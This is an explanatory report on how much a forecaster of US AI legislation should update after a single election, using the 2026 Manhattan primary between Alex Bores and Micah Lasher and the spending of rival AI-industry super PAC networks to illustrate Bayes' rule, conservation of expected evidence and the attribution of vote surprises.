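# How much to update on a single election when forecasting AI policy

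## What is being forecast, and the race used as the example

Forecasters of AI policy estimate the probability of political events, such as a legislature passing an AI law before a given date, and update their estimates as news comes in. Elections prompt a lot of updating because they fall on a known day, produce a winner and set off a week of commentary on what the victory meant. But a law depends on hundreds of legislators, a president, lobbyists, public opinion and the calendar, and one race affects only a small part of this. This report is about how much a forecast about AI law should change after one race.

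How much to update on an election depends on what is being forecast. A useful example is whether the United States will enact, by 31 December 2027, a federal statute that places binding safety duties on the developers of the most capable AI models. Both houses of Congress must pass the statute, and either the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. A duty is binding if a developer who ignores it faces a legal penalty. Such duties could include testing models for dangerous abilities or reporting accidents to a regulator. A presidential order, a voluntary agreement with the companies, or a state law would not count.

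A federal statute that only preempted (overrode) state AI laws would not count either. Much of the American argument over AI law is about preemption, so a forecaster has to distinguish the chance that Congress passes something on AI from the chance that it puts duties on developers.

In the summer of 2026, the prospects for AI legislation in Congress looked modest. In WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), a report by NPR (which has Anthropic among its funders), Shannon Bond and Eric McDaniel found wide agreement in both parties that Congress should set some rules for AI, but very little work on writing them. They also noted that most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. AI legislation would therefore almost certainly need support from both parties.

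### Bayes' rule in odds form

Suppose a forecaster gives the statute a 20 percent chance. The number is only for illustration. It is the forecaster's prior, the probability held before new evidence arrives. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, fixes how much the prior should change, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 20 percent becomes 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25, or 1 to 4. The rule is then a single multiplication:

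new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the statute will pass, divided by the probability of seeing the same evidence if it will not.

Suppose the Senate leaders of both parties jointly schedule a vote on an AI safety bill. The forecaster expects this in 60 of every 100 futures where the statute passes and 15 of every 100 where it fails. The likelihood ratio is 60 / 15 = 4, so the odds of passage rise from 0.25 to 1 and the probability rises from 20 to 50 percent. If instead one more senator gives a speech in favor of AI safety rules, which the forecaster expects in 66 of every 100 futures where the statute passes and 55 of every 100 where it fails, the ratio is 66 / 55 = 1.2. The odds then rise from 0.25 to 0.30, and the probability rises from 20 to about 23 percent.

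How dramatic or expensive the event was does not affect the size of the update. Even a very surprising event has a likelihood ratio of 1, and should leave the forecast unchanged, if it was equally surprising whether or not the country was on its way to the statute. After an election, the arithmetic is trivial, but it is hard to estimate how much more likely the result was in a country on its way to the statute than in one that is not.

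### Two networks of AI money

Federal law limits what a donor may give to a candidate's campaign, but it does not limit independent expenditures, meaning money spent for or against a candidate without coordinating with any campaign. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums in this way. These groups are not always well separated from the campaigns. *How Big Money Lost and Small Donors Won* (2025), a study of New York City elections by the civic group Citizens Union, treats the ban on coordination there as nominal.

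Two networks of such groups brought the AI industry's disagreements into the 2026 elections. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the AI search company Perplexity and others launched one of them, Leading the Future, in August 2025 with more than $100 million (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). By April 2026 it reported having raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*). It works partly through affiliated super PACs, including Think Big and American Mission.

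The network's stated mission is to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China take the lead in AI, along with the politicians who support them. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the practical aim as one national framework that preempts state AI laws. The industry argues that fifty separate regimes would slow development. The network rejects the label "anti-regulation", and its spokesperson said in The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* that any such claim was "flat wrong". Headlines often call the network "OpenAI", but the main donors that WYSU names are Brockman and an investor in OpenAI, not the company itself.

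Public First is on the other side. Its core is a nonprofit, Public First Action, which does not have to publish its donors. The only donor it has disclosed is Anthropic, which develops Claude and announced a $20 million gift in February 2026. The nonprofit has ties to three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy, which backs Democrats; Defending Our Values, which backs Republicans; and the bipartisan Public First PAC. Former congressman Brad Carson, one of its leaders, told Axios in April that it had more than $50 million. Public First wants federal regulation of AI, but it opposes preempting state laws until federal rules are strong enough to replace them.

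Both networks say they want a federal framework, but they differ over how demanding it should be and what should happen to state law in the meantime. Congress could satisfy the sample question with a statute that one network supports and the other opposes, or with a compromise that combines substantive duties with preemption of state law.

### The primary of 23 June 2026

New York's 12th congressional district covers the middle of Manhattan, from 14th Street to the top of Central Park, and has the highest income per head of any district in the country. Its longtime congressman, the Democrat Jerry Nadler, decided to retire. The district is so heavily Democratic that the party's voters effectively choose his successor in the primary, the election that selects their candidate for the general election in November.

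Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and former employee of the data company Palantir, entered the race in October 2025. He had sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version of it that year. Leading the Future made him its most prominent target. An early advertisement against him warned that laws like the RAISE Act would produce a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules.

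By February Think Big had spent $1.1 million attacking Bores, and Public First's Democratic arm had responded by spending $450,000 to support him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Other pro-Bores groups followed. The cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, whom Fortune (2026) identifies as an Anthropic investor, set up a super PAC called You Can Push Back. Another super PAC, Dream NYC, started with a very large donation from a single Anthropic employee.

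Accounts differ on how much Bores wanted a campaign about AI. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* describes AI regulation as a key element of his platform. *Why corporate AI super PACs spent $27 million on a local election* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that Bores and his staff repeatedly said they had never planned to put AI safety at the center of the campaign, and that the feuding super PACs had attached that label to him.

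His main opponent was Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman. Lasher had worked for Nadler, Hochul and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and all three endorsed him. Bloomberg also paid for a super PAC to support him. Lasher campaigned on housing, affordability and his long record in Democratic politics. He too had backed the RAISE Act, as a co-sponsor, and he supports a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, but the AI groups left him almost entirely alone.

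The other serious candidates, all either better known or late-rising, were Jack Schlossberg, the grandson of John F. Kennedy; George Conway, a former Republican turned critic of Donald Trump; and Nina Schwalbe, a public health scientist. In the last independent public poll, in May, Bores and Lasher were about level.

Lasher won with 39 percent of the vote to 35 for Bores, 11 for Schlossberg, 7 for Schwalbe and 6 for Conway, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan*, with 98 percent of scanners reporting. In his victory speech he told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either. He won the general election in November and takes his seat in January 2027, which gives him a vote in the House for the last year of the period the sample question covers.

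### The totals and the headlines

Published figures for the AI money in this race range from under $10 million to more than $29 million. Most come from campaign finance reports filed with the Federal Election Commission (FEC). The *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* from Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, links each entry to its filing. NPR drew its figures from the same records, both for the later WYSU report and for an earlier version, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

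| Count | Date | For Bores | Against Bores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | early June | $5.5M | $4.2M | $9.7M |
| Michigan Public | 22 June | not split | not split | over $15M |
| Nguyen, from Transformer's data | 23 June | $19.4M | $8.15M | $27.8M |
| City & State, from Politico's tally | 23 June | about $18M | about $8M | about $26M |
| NOTUS, the two main networks only | 23 June | about $13M | about $8M | about $21M |
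| WYSU, all AI and tech groups | 14 July | not split | not split | over $29M |

The spending totals differ mostly because they were counted on different dates. Outside groups must report large purchases to the FEC within 48 hours, and within 24 hours in the last weeks of a campaign, so the running total rose almost daily. It nearly tripled in the three weeks before the vote. NPR's figure for groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $15 million on the eve of the primary to $23 million in the July update.

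The remaining difference comes from which groups each outlet included. The $13 million that NOTUS reports for Bores covers Public First alone. Larsen's super PAC added $3.3 million, and Dream NYC and some smaller groups added more. If about $8 million of the July total went against Bores, some $21 million was for him. Leading the Future's spokesperson gave the same figure when blaming "Anthropic and its allies" for starting the spending war, so the amount, at least, looks right. The familiar $27 million is a fair count of what the groups had reported by the day of the vote, but $29 million is probably closer to the full amount.

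None of these totals includes Bloomberg's money. The *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) that his super PAC, Stand for New York PAC, filed with the FEC lists $10 million in receipts, all from him. By 3 June the group had spent $7.5 million on independent expenditures and $1.2 million on running costs such as research, lawyers and consultants. News reports that it spent $10 million on Lasher match the sum Bloomberg gave, but the amount spent on advertising was probably a little smaller.

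Outside spending that favored Bores was nearly equal to outside spending that favored Lasher or attacked Bores, if Bloomberg's money is included. Leaving Bloomberg out makes the spending look lopsided, with $19 million or more for Bores and $8 million against him.

News outlets drew incompatible lessons from the race. City & State listed OpenAI among the night's winners, and NOTUS described the result as a disappointment for Public First. Axios, however, reported that AI money was meeting resistance, and The Verge's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* (2026) called the contest a draw. OPB's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* (2026) treated the day's primaries across the state as a sign of where the whole party was heading.

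Several of these accounts rest on a referendum reading, which treats a candidate's win or loss as the voters' verdict on one issue. NOTUS, for example, reported that observers saw the Bores result as a likely indicator of what Democratic voters think about AI. Other outlets emphasized other issues. Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026) described the candidates' views on Israel as a key focus. In The New Yorker's informal canvass of the district, residents brought up affordability, Israel, resistance to Trump and the direction of the Democratic Party. The ballot also offered little choice on AI law. When The New Yorker asked Bores to name a policy on which he and Lasher disagreed, he could not think of one.

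## Setting the forecast before the vote

Forecasters are most likely to overreact to an election in the week after it, when everyone knows who won and most explanations sound obvious. Before the vote, a forecaster can fix the question, choose a prior, estimate each candidate's chance of winning and write down what the forecast will become after each result. On election night, they then mostly need to look up the forecast for the actual result.

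### The question and the prior

Two people who disagree about AI should still agree on whether the forecast event has happened. The sample question already has a deadline and a definition of a binding duty, but the forecaster should also decide in advance how to treat borderline cases. Suppose the president signs a defense bill in November 2027 that requires AI developers to report accidents starting in 2029. The duty should count because Congress enacted it before the deadline, even though no developer has to comply yet. The forecaster should write this down before anyone has a stake in the answer. Details like this often decide bets on prediction markets, where people buy contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explains the slang term traders use for someone who judges events correctly but loses on the small print.

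The prior should start from a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before. The hard part is choosing what counts as similar. Congress enacts only a few percent of the bills its members introduce, but that rate is too low for the sample question because many bills can address the same subject, and passing any one of them would be enough. A better base rate is how often Congress regulates a whole subject. Suppose a forecaster concludes from past technologies that Congress passes a major regulatory statute on a given one about once in ten years. The chance of such a statute in the 18 months between the New York primary and the end of 2027 is then about 14 percent.

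She might raise that number because members of both parties say they want AI rules, and lower it because few had started writing any. I would not trust any estimate here to the nearest percentage point, but 20 percent, the prior from the earlier example, is reasonable.

### The candidates' chances

The best public record of forecasts for the New York race comes from Eric Neyman, who writes about political donations. On the day Bores entered the race, Neyman's *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (2025) gave Bores a 20 percent chance of winning and Lasher 50 to 60 percent. Neyman expected Nadler to endorse Lasher. Bores's advantages were his reputation as an effective legislator and his ties to labor unions. Neyman guessed that Lasher would get 35 percent of the vote, Bores 25 percent and the city council member Erik Bottcher 15 percent, with the rest scattered. He was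 urging readers to donate to Bores and planned to give $7,000 himself, so he had no obvious motive to make Bores look weak.

Six months later, Neyman's *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (2026) raised the estimate to 30 percent. Neyman attributed the change to several small updates rather than one large one, and he thought Leading the Future's attacks had helped Bores by winning him favorable press. The prediction markets he cited also had Bores at 30 percent, but they had Lasher at 45 percent and Schlossberg at 25, while Neyman had them at 55 and 15.

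By the eve of the vote, traders gave Schlossberg almost no chance. In *NY-12 Democratic Primary Odds*, Hoey (2026) reported prices on the prediction market Kalshi of 61 percent for Lasher, 33 for Bores and 2 for Schlossberg. In *Prediction Markets Treat New York House Primaries as Wrapped*, Evans (2026) reported 68 for Lasher, 32 for Bores and 2.6 for Schlossberg. Evans's prices add up to more than 100, so a forecaster should divide each by the total, which lowers Bores to 31. Evans also noted that the polls showed a much more open race than the prices did. Still, the April and June estimates all put Bores at a little under one chance in three.

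### Why the forecasts must average to the prior

A candidate's chance of winning limits how much a forecaster can update on the result. Take Bores at 30 percent and the statute at 20 percent. Suppose the forecaster decides that a Bores win would add 3.5 points, taking the statute to 23.5 percent. (The 3.5 is there only to show the arithmetic.) She can no longer choose freely what to write for a loss. In 100 possible futures, Bores wins 30, and the statute passes in about 7 of those. It passes in 20 of the 100 overall, so it must pass in about 13 of the 70 futures where he loses, which is 18.5 percent. A loss may therefore subtract only 1.5 points:

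0.30 × 23.5 + 0.70 × 18.5 = 20

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gave this rule its popular name. Statisticians know it as the law of total expectation. Write H for the event being forecast and E for the result of the vote. H can happen either together with E or without it, so

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

where P(H | E) means the probability of H once the forecaster has learned E. The two possible later forecasts, weighted by how likely each result is, have to average to the forecast she holds now. If they average to something higher, her present forecast is too low and she should raise it today.

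Yudkowsky illustrates the mistake with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and published an attack on the trials in 1631. If an accused woman was afraid in prison, the court took her fear as proof of guilt. If she was calm, the court took that as proof too, because witches were believed to put on a bold front. The same mistake is easy to make about elections. Had Bores won, a commentator could have said that voters want AI companies regulated, which makes a law more likely. After he lost, the same commentator could say that the industry's spending will provoke a backlash, which makes a law more likely. Either story could be true. But anyone who believes a loss makes the law more likely must also believe a win would have made it less likely, and few people who tell the backlash story would accept that.

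Rearranging the equation gives a useful shortcut. Call the difference between the two conditional forecasts the gap. Here it is 23.5 minus 18.5, or 5 points. Then

size of the update = gap × probability of the result that did not happen

A Bores win moves the forecast by 5 × 0.70 = 3.5 points and a loss moves it by 5 × 0.30 = 1.5. If the gap stays at 5 points, the updates for other starting chances are:

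| Chance of a Bores win before the vote | Update after a win | Update after a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (Neyman, October 2025) | +4.0 points | −1.0 point |
| 30% (Neyman, April 2026) | +3.5 points | −1.5 points |
| 50% | +2.5 points | −2.5 points |
| 90% | +0.5 points | −4.5 points |

An expected result justifies only a small update because the forecast already allows for most of it, while a surprise can justify a larger one. For the same reason, a forecaster should update a little before the vote whenever a candidate's chances change. When Neyman's estimate of Bores's chances rose from 20 to 30 percent, two months before the primary, a forecaster who thought the statute was 5 points more likely if Bores won should have raised its probability by half a point.

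Financial markets behave in much this way. Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Partisan Impacts on the Economy*, tracked prices every ten minutes on the day of the 2004 presidential election. In the afternoon, leaked exit polls wrongly pointed to a defeat for George W. Bush. His chance of re-election on a prediction market fell from about 55 to 30 percent, and contracts on the S&P 500 share index fell by nearly 1 percent. As the real count came in, his chance rose to 95 percent and the index rose by 1.5 percent. Investors repriced shares each time the probability changed, without waiting for a declared winner. From those movements, the economists estimated that shares were worth 1.5 to 2 percent more under Bush than under his opponent, John Kerry. Share prices reflected most of that gain by midnight.

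In the New York primary, Kalshi gave Lasher a 68 percent chance of winning and Adriano Espaillat, the incumbent in the 13th district, 69 percent. Lasher won. Espaillat lost to Darializa Avila Chevalier by 45.7 percent to 49.5, according to the certified count in Akashic's *New York 13th Congressional District Democratic primary* (2026). The size of the update also depends on the gap between the forecast if the favorite wins and the forecast if the favorite loses. If that gap were the same for both races, as it might be for the question of whether established Democrats will keep losing primaries, Espaillat's defeat would justify more than twice as large an update as Lasher's victory. For a question on which the 13th district had no bearing, the gap is zero, and even a shocking result there should not change the forecast.

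### How large a gap to write down

Conservation of expected evidence only checks that a set of forecasts is consistent, so the size of the gap between them needs a separate justification. Forecasts of 55 percent after a Bores win and 5 percent after a loss would also average to 20 percent, but they would imply that one House primary in Manhattan nearly decides the matter.

One way to set the forecast before the vote is to ask people in advance how they would update on each outcome. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three highly skilled general forecasters about which events would most change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They accepted only events that the person thought at least 10 percent likely, and turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight skilled forecasters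 then stated how they would update if each question came out yes and if it came out no. Metaculus, in its own *Conditional Trees* (2024), opened some of the questions to the public in the same format, which an AI policy forecaster could copy for elections.

McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by "value of information", which weighs the size of an update by how likely it is. An event that would transform the forecast but will almost certainly not happen scores low. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites, though this factor is rough because there were only eight forecasters. The popular questions probably scored lower because people are drawn to questions that interest them in their own right, and those need not be good indicators of anything else. A primary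 with $27 million of AI money and national press coverage is that kind of question. Even with a 5-point gap, the average update to expect from it is 0.30 × 3.5 + 0.70 × 1.5 = 2.1 points.

### What a result reveals and what it causes

The gap is easier to estimate in parts, because an election can change a forecast through three channels. First, the votes reveal something that was already true of the public. Second, the winner will vote, draft bills and lobby colleagues differently than the loser would have. Third, legislators, donors and companies change their behavior because of what they think happened. A forecaster should judge each channel separately and then add up the effects, which may point in opposite directions.

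The first channel, unlike the other two, involves no causation. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight illustrates the difference with vitamin D in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, an essay on using prediction markets to make decisions. People with high vitamin D levels are only about 56 percent as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but randomized trials suggest that taking the vitamin lowers the risk only a little, if at all. People with high levels also tend to be richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, which helps explain the gap. Learning that a stranger has high vitamin D should therefore raise a forecast of their survival far more than giving them pills would. Similarly, if Bores had won his seat in a lottery, Congress would have gained the same member, but nobody would have learned anything about voters.

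Mixing up the two can lead to large errors. Snowberg and colleagues also tried the ordinary method of correlating daily share prices with Bush's chances over the 17 months before the election. The apparent effect of a Bush victory on shares was about ten times as large as on election night, probably because good economic news had been raising both share prices and his chances. For oil, the ordinary method also got the direction wrong. Election night showed that traders expected higher oil prices under Bush, but in the daily data his chances rose when oil got cheaper, since cheap oil helped him.

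Economist Robin Hanson's *Conditional Close Election Markets* proposes a way to separate them. Hanson imagines voters who prefer Republicans when they see a war coming. Forecasts of war deaths would then be higher after a Republican win, even if Republicans would run the war with fewer deaths. He would therefore compare forecasts only for narrow wins and narrow losses. When an election is almost tied, the country is in the same condition whichever side wins, so any difference between the two forecasts must come from the winner's effects. Those effects include other people's reactions, so the comparison isolates the second and third channels together.

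Lasher won the New York race by four points. If 4 voters in every 100 had switched from Lasher to Bores, Bores would have won by the same margin. That is 3,600 people on the turnout of about 90,000 that Neyman had expected. Manhattan Democrats' views on AI would have been almost identical, but the headlines would have changed and the district would have sent a different person to Congress. Neyman predicted that legislators would draw very different lessons from a one-point win and a one-point loss, and thought they would be wrong to do so.

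Lasher takes the seat whether Bores loses by four points or by thirty, but a thirty-point loss would show much weaker support for Bores. A forecaster can learn from the margin only if she has written down the margin she expected. Neyman's guess in October implied a ten-point loss, so Bores's four-point loss was six points better than expected. The May poll had the two candidates about level, so against the poll he did about four points worse. The same result is mildly encouraging by the first comparison and mildly discouraging by the second, and after the vote it is tempting for a forecaster to pick whichever comparison she prefers.

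The list of possible results should therefore include the margin as well as the winner. The next table splits the earlier 23.5 and 18.5 percent into four cases, for a forecaster who expected Bores to lose clearly. "Narrow" means by five points or less, and the numbers are again invented.

| Result | Chance before the vote | Forecast for the statute afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Clear Bores win | 20% | 24% |
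| Narrow Bores win | 10% | 22.5% |
| Narrow Bores loss | 10% | 20% |
| Clear Bores loss | 60% | 18.25% |

The four forecasts, weighted by the probability of each outcome, still average 20 percent. The 2.5-point gap between the forecasts for a narrow win and a narrow loss comes almost entirely from who holds the seat and how other people react. The 1.75-point gap between the forecasts for a narrow loss and a clear loss comes mostly from what the forecaster would learn about voters. A narrow loss, such as one by four points, would be better news about voters than she expected but worse news about who would sit in Congress. These effects cancel, so she would leave her forecast at 20 percent.

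## What one result reveals about voters' views on AI

The result of the New York race differed from the last public poll by four points, and voters' views on AI are only one possible explanation. Nadler's endorsement of Lasher, Bloomberg's $10 million, the collapse of Schlossberg's support or a polling error could also have caused the difference. A forecaster sees only the total difference and has to decide how much of it to attribute to AI.

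### Dividing up a surprise

A simple model treats a candidate's margin, in percentage points, as a sum:

result = district baseline + national swing + candidate qualities + effect of the AI issue + noise

The baseline is how the district usually votes. The national swing is the shift in votes that all districts share in a given year. In a primary, the equivalent is a mood across the whole party, such as impatience with incumbents. Candidate qualities include experience, fame, endorsements and money. The effect of the AI issue is the number of points a candidate gained or lost because of their position on AI. Noise is everything else, including errors in the polls used to set the expected result.

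Before the vote, the forecaster estimates each term, and each estimate will be somewhat wrong. The surprise is the sum of those errors. To divide the surprise among the terms, she needs to know how wrong each estimate was likely to be. The usual measure is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between a quantity and its expected value. Its square is the variance, and if the errors are independent, the variance of the surprise is the sum of their variances.

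Suppose the AI issue's effect on the margin has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the combined effect of everything else has a standard deviation of 8 points. Eight points is realistic for a primary, where polls often miss the final margin by that much. It could come from 6 points for candidate qualities, 3 for the baseline, 3 for the swing and a little over 3 for noise, because the squares of these add up to 36 + 9 + 9 + 10 = 64, which is 8 squared.

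One point of margin is a reasonable guess for AI's effect on the vote. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, as saying that AI came last among the things that drove votes in the November midterms, at 1 percent. If one voter in 100 decides based on AI, and all of them vote the same way instead of splitting evenly, the margin moves by one point.

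Now call the AI part of the surprise *i* and the rest *o*. The forecaster knows that *i* + *o* = 4. If both errors follow the familiar bell curve, the most probable split is the one that minimizes

*i*² / Var(issue) + *o*² / Var(everything else)

This happens when *i* and *o* are in proportion to their variances, so

share of the surprise to credit to the issue = Var(issue) / (Var(issue) + Var(everything else))

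With standard deviations of 1 and 8, the share is 1 / (1 + 64), or about 1.5 percent. The four-point surprise lowers the forecaster's estimate of the AI issue's effect on Bores's result by 0.06 points. If she had started from Neyman's October guess, which Bores beat by six points, she would raise the estimate by 0.09 points. Either way, she learns almost nothing about voters' views on AI, and the standard deviation of her estimate falls only from 1 point to 0.99.

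The answer depends on how much she thinks AI could have mattered. If she gives AI's effect a standard deviation of 3 points, its expected share of the four-point surprise rises to 12 percent, or half a point. With a standard deviation of 5 points, it rises to 28 percent, or 1.1 points. Reading a lot into one race therefore requires believing, before seeing the result, that AI can easily move a race by several points.

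### Adding more races

More races help because unrelated errors partly cancel. Suppose AI was an issue in 20 races, with the same effect in each, and the forecaster averages the 20 surprises. If the other errors are independent, the variance of their average is 64 / 20 = 3.2, down from 64 for a single race. The share of the average surprise to credit to AI rises to 1 / 4.2, or about 24 percent.

But the errors are not independent, because a national swing pushes all the races in the same direction. If the swing has a standard deviation of 3 points, it accounts for 9 of the 64 units of variance, and averaging reduces only the other 55. With 20 races, the variance of everything except the issue is 9 + 55 / 20 = 11.75, and the issue's share is about 8 percent.

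| Races averaged | Share if all other errors are independent | Share if a 3-point swing is common to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 24% | 8% |
| 100 | 61% | 9.5% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 10% |

The share never passes 10 percent, no matter how many races she adds, because she cannot tell a 3-point national swing from a 3-point effect of AI.

This problem arose in November 2026. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*, a roundup for the elections encyclopedia Ballotpedia, reported that Democrats had gained a net 262 state legislative seats as of two days after the vote, with some races still uncalled. They had added members in 54 chambers across 33 states, and Republicans in none. In such a year, almost any list of Democrats would look successful, whether or not a forecaster had chosen them for their views on AI.

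The New York primaries also had a shared swing. OPB reported that Mayor Zohran Mamdani endorsed candidates in three contested House primaries, and all three won on the day Bores lost, two of them against incumbents. Israel was one of the deciding factors in both of those races. A forecaster who counted the wins as evidence of voters' views on AI regulation, because the left tends to favor it, would mostly be measuring the strength of the left.

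#### Special elections as a barometer

Because races tend to shift together, groups of them can also help predict the next national result. Commentators often treat special elections, which fill seats that fall vacant between general elections, as early signs of that result. Smith and Brunell (2010), in *Special Elections to the U.S. House of Representatives*, tested this idea on about a century of House contests. They found that when seats changed hands in special elections, the party that gained them also tended to gain seats at the next general election.

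Taken together, many special elections can measure the national swing, because differences in their baselines and candidates average out. A single special election has all the problems of a single primary. Even a large group can mislead if the people who vote in special elections are unusual. Democrats beat expectations in these contests through much of 2023 and 2024, then lost the White House and the Senate in November 2024, partly because the people who vote most regularly had become more Democratic than other voters.

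A run of special elections can reasonably change a forecast of which party will control Congress, but it is much weaker evidence of what voters want done with AI.

#### Comparing candidates who took different sides

To separate an issue from the national swing, a forecaster can compare candidates of the same party in the same year who took different positions. The swing affects both groups, so subtracting one group's average from the other's cancels it. With 100 races on each side and the same 55 units of local variance as before, the remaining local variance is 55 / 100 + 55 / 100 = 1.1. The issue's share is then 1 / 2.1, or about 48 percent, far above the 10 percent ceiling.

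*One Vote Out of Step?* (Nyhan, McGhee, Sides and colleagues, 2012) used this kind of comparison to study the 2010 midterms, when Republicans gained 63 House seats. That March, 34 House Democrats had voted against President Obama's health care law, while the rest had voted for it. The study compared how the two groups did in November, allowing for differences between their districts, and found that supporting the law lowered incumbents' vote share by several points. Surveys suggested this was because constituents saw members who had voted for the law as more liberal and further from their own views.

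They then simulated an election in which Democrats in competitive districts had voted against the law. On average, the party kept about 25 more seats, roughly what it needed to hold the House, and it kept its majority in 62 percent of the simulations.

This is good evidence that one issue can matter a great deal in a national election. But the circumstances were very favorable to finding an effect. Health care had dominated politics for more than a year, every incumbent had a recorded vote on the same bill, and there were more than 200 races to compare. Even so, the researchers could conclude only that the law probably caused Democrats to lose the House. Democrats also chose how to vote, so those who voted no may have differed from their colleagues in ways the researchers could not measure, such as a long-standing reputation for independence.

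Congress has held no comparable vote on safety duties for AI developers, so nobody can yet repeat the study for the sample question.

### Signs that a race was not a referendum

The model takes the standard deviation of the AI issue as given, but a forecaster can estimate it from the campaign. For voters' views on AI to affect the result, the candidates must differ on AI, voters must hear about the difference, and enough of them must care. If any of these is missing, the issue's standard deviation should be well below 1 point. If it is 0.3 points, a four-point surprise moves the estimate by less than 0.01.

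The New York race fails the first condition almost completely, because Bores and Lasher had both backed the RAISE Act. A voter who badly wanted AI regulation had some reason to prefer Bores, who had emphasized the issue more, but would have gotten a supporter of regulation whichever of the two won.

Voters angry at AI companies also had reasons to vote either way. Leading the Future had attacked Bores, but groups linked to Anthropic had spent even more on helping him. Even if anger at the industry moved thousands of votes, the result does not show in which direction. OPB concluded that it was unclear whether the attention had helped or hurt Bores's chances. Despite losing, Bores also read the result as a referendum, saying in his concession that the companies had learned "just how ready people are to push back".

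Advertisements are useful evidence about the second and third conditions, because the groups that pay for them usually poll first and run whatever works. A group that cares only about AI but advertises about something else has probably found that AI does not move voters. Think Big's early advertisement attacked the RAISE Act, but the group later criticized Bores over Palantir's work for the immigration agency ICE. That criticism was presumably more likely to sway Manhattan Democrats than a complaint about state AI laws.

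The third condition concerns salience, or how much an issue matters to voters compared with other issues. When Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, asked voters to rank 39 issues, AI came well down the list. People can hold a firm opinion on an issue ranked this low and still vote based on something else. The $29 million spent in New York must have raised the salience of AI there above the national level, but it could not create a disagreement between the candidates.

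### How much AI mattered in the midterms

Claims about how much AI mattered to voters in November 2026 look contradictory. Cygnal's figure was 1 percent. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), based on the network's exit polls, reported that AI data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, were a major factor for over half of voters. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) restated this as data centers being "a top issue" for a majority.

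The polls used different questions. A voter can call many issues a major factor, and CBS News added that data centers were not the most crucial one. Other subjects came first when voters had to choose. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reported that about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy. Xu, Tang and Smedley (2026), in *The Receipts*, surveyed 3,000 midterm voters for the progressive polling project Navigator Research and let them pick five issues. Inflation and the cost of living came first with 60 percent, followed by jobs and the economy (39), health care (34), Social Security and Medicare (33), corruption (33) and immigration (30).

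The best reading is that many voters disliked data centers but few chose candidates because of them. In exit polls reported by CBS News, most Republicans also opposed a new data center in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

#### The case that AI decided some races

A 1-percent issue can still decide a close race, and several November contests met the conditions that New York did not. In South Carolina, the Republican senator Darline Graham said in an August debate that "we need to build data centers". Pro-AI groups had given her $4.5 million, over three times as much as any other candidate (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). Her Democratic opponent, the physician Andrews, set up a website called DataCenterDarline.com, and an outside group used the nickname in advertisements. A poll at the end of October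 had the two tied at 48 percent, and Andrews won the election.

In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown defeated Senator Jon Husted after calling him "the face of data centers" (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). The Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia took hard-line positions on data centers in their platforms, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Chow (2026) wrote in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centers helped shape key races.

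AI was quite plausibly pivotal in South Carolina. The candidates were tied, so an effect of one or two points was enough to decide the race. Any other factor of that size would also have been enough, and it took a large national swing to produce a tie in a traditionally safe Republican state. Andrews told Rouhandeh that voters wanted a senator who would lower their costs, end the war with Iran, stand up to data centers and special interests, and fix health care. The result alone cannot prove that AI decided the race, because a Democratic wave could have produced the same result without any data center issue.

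Broader attempts to show an effect have tended to leave out a comparison group. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members of Congress from AI skeptic to AI booster and reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time of publication, or 87 percent, were boosters. It concluded that boosters were the most likely to lose, but that depends on what share of the winning Republicans were boosters. If that share was also 87 percent, boosters and skeptics lost at the same rate. On data centers at least, support was normal for the party, with congressional Republicans averaging 3.64 on the five-point scale. The article also reports two boosters among five defeated senators as 60 percent, which is correct only if Graham is counted as a third, and she had served too briefly to have a score.

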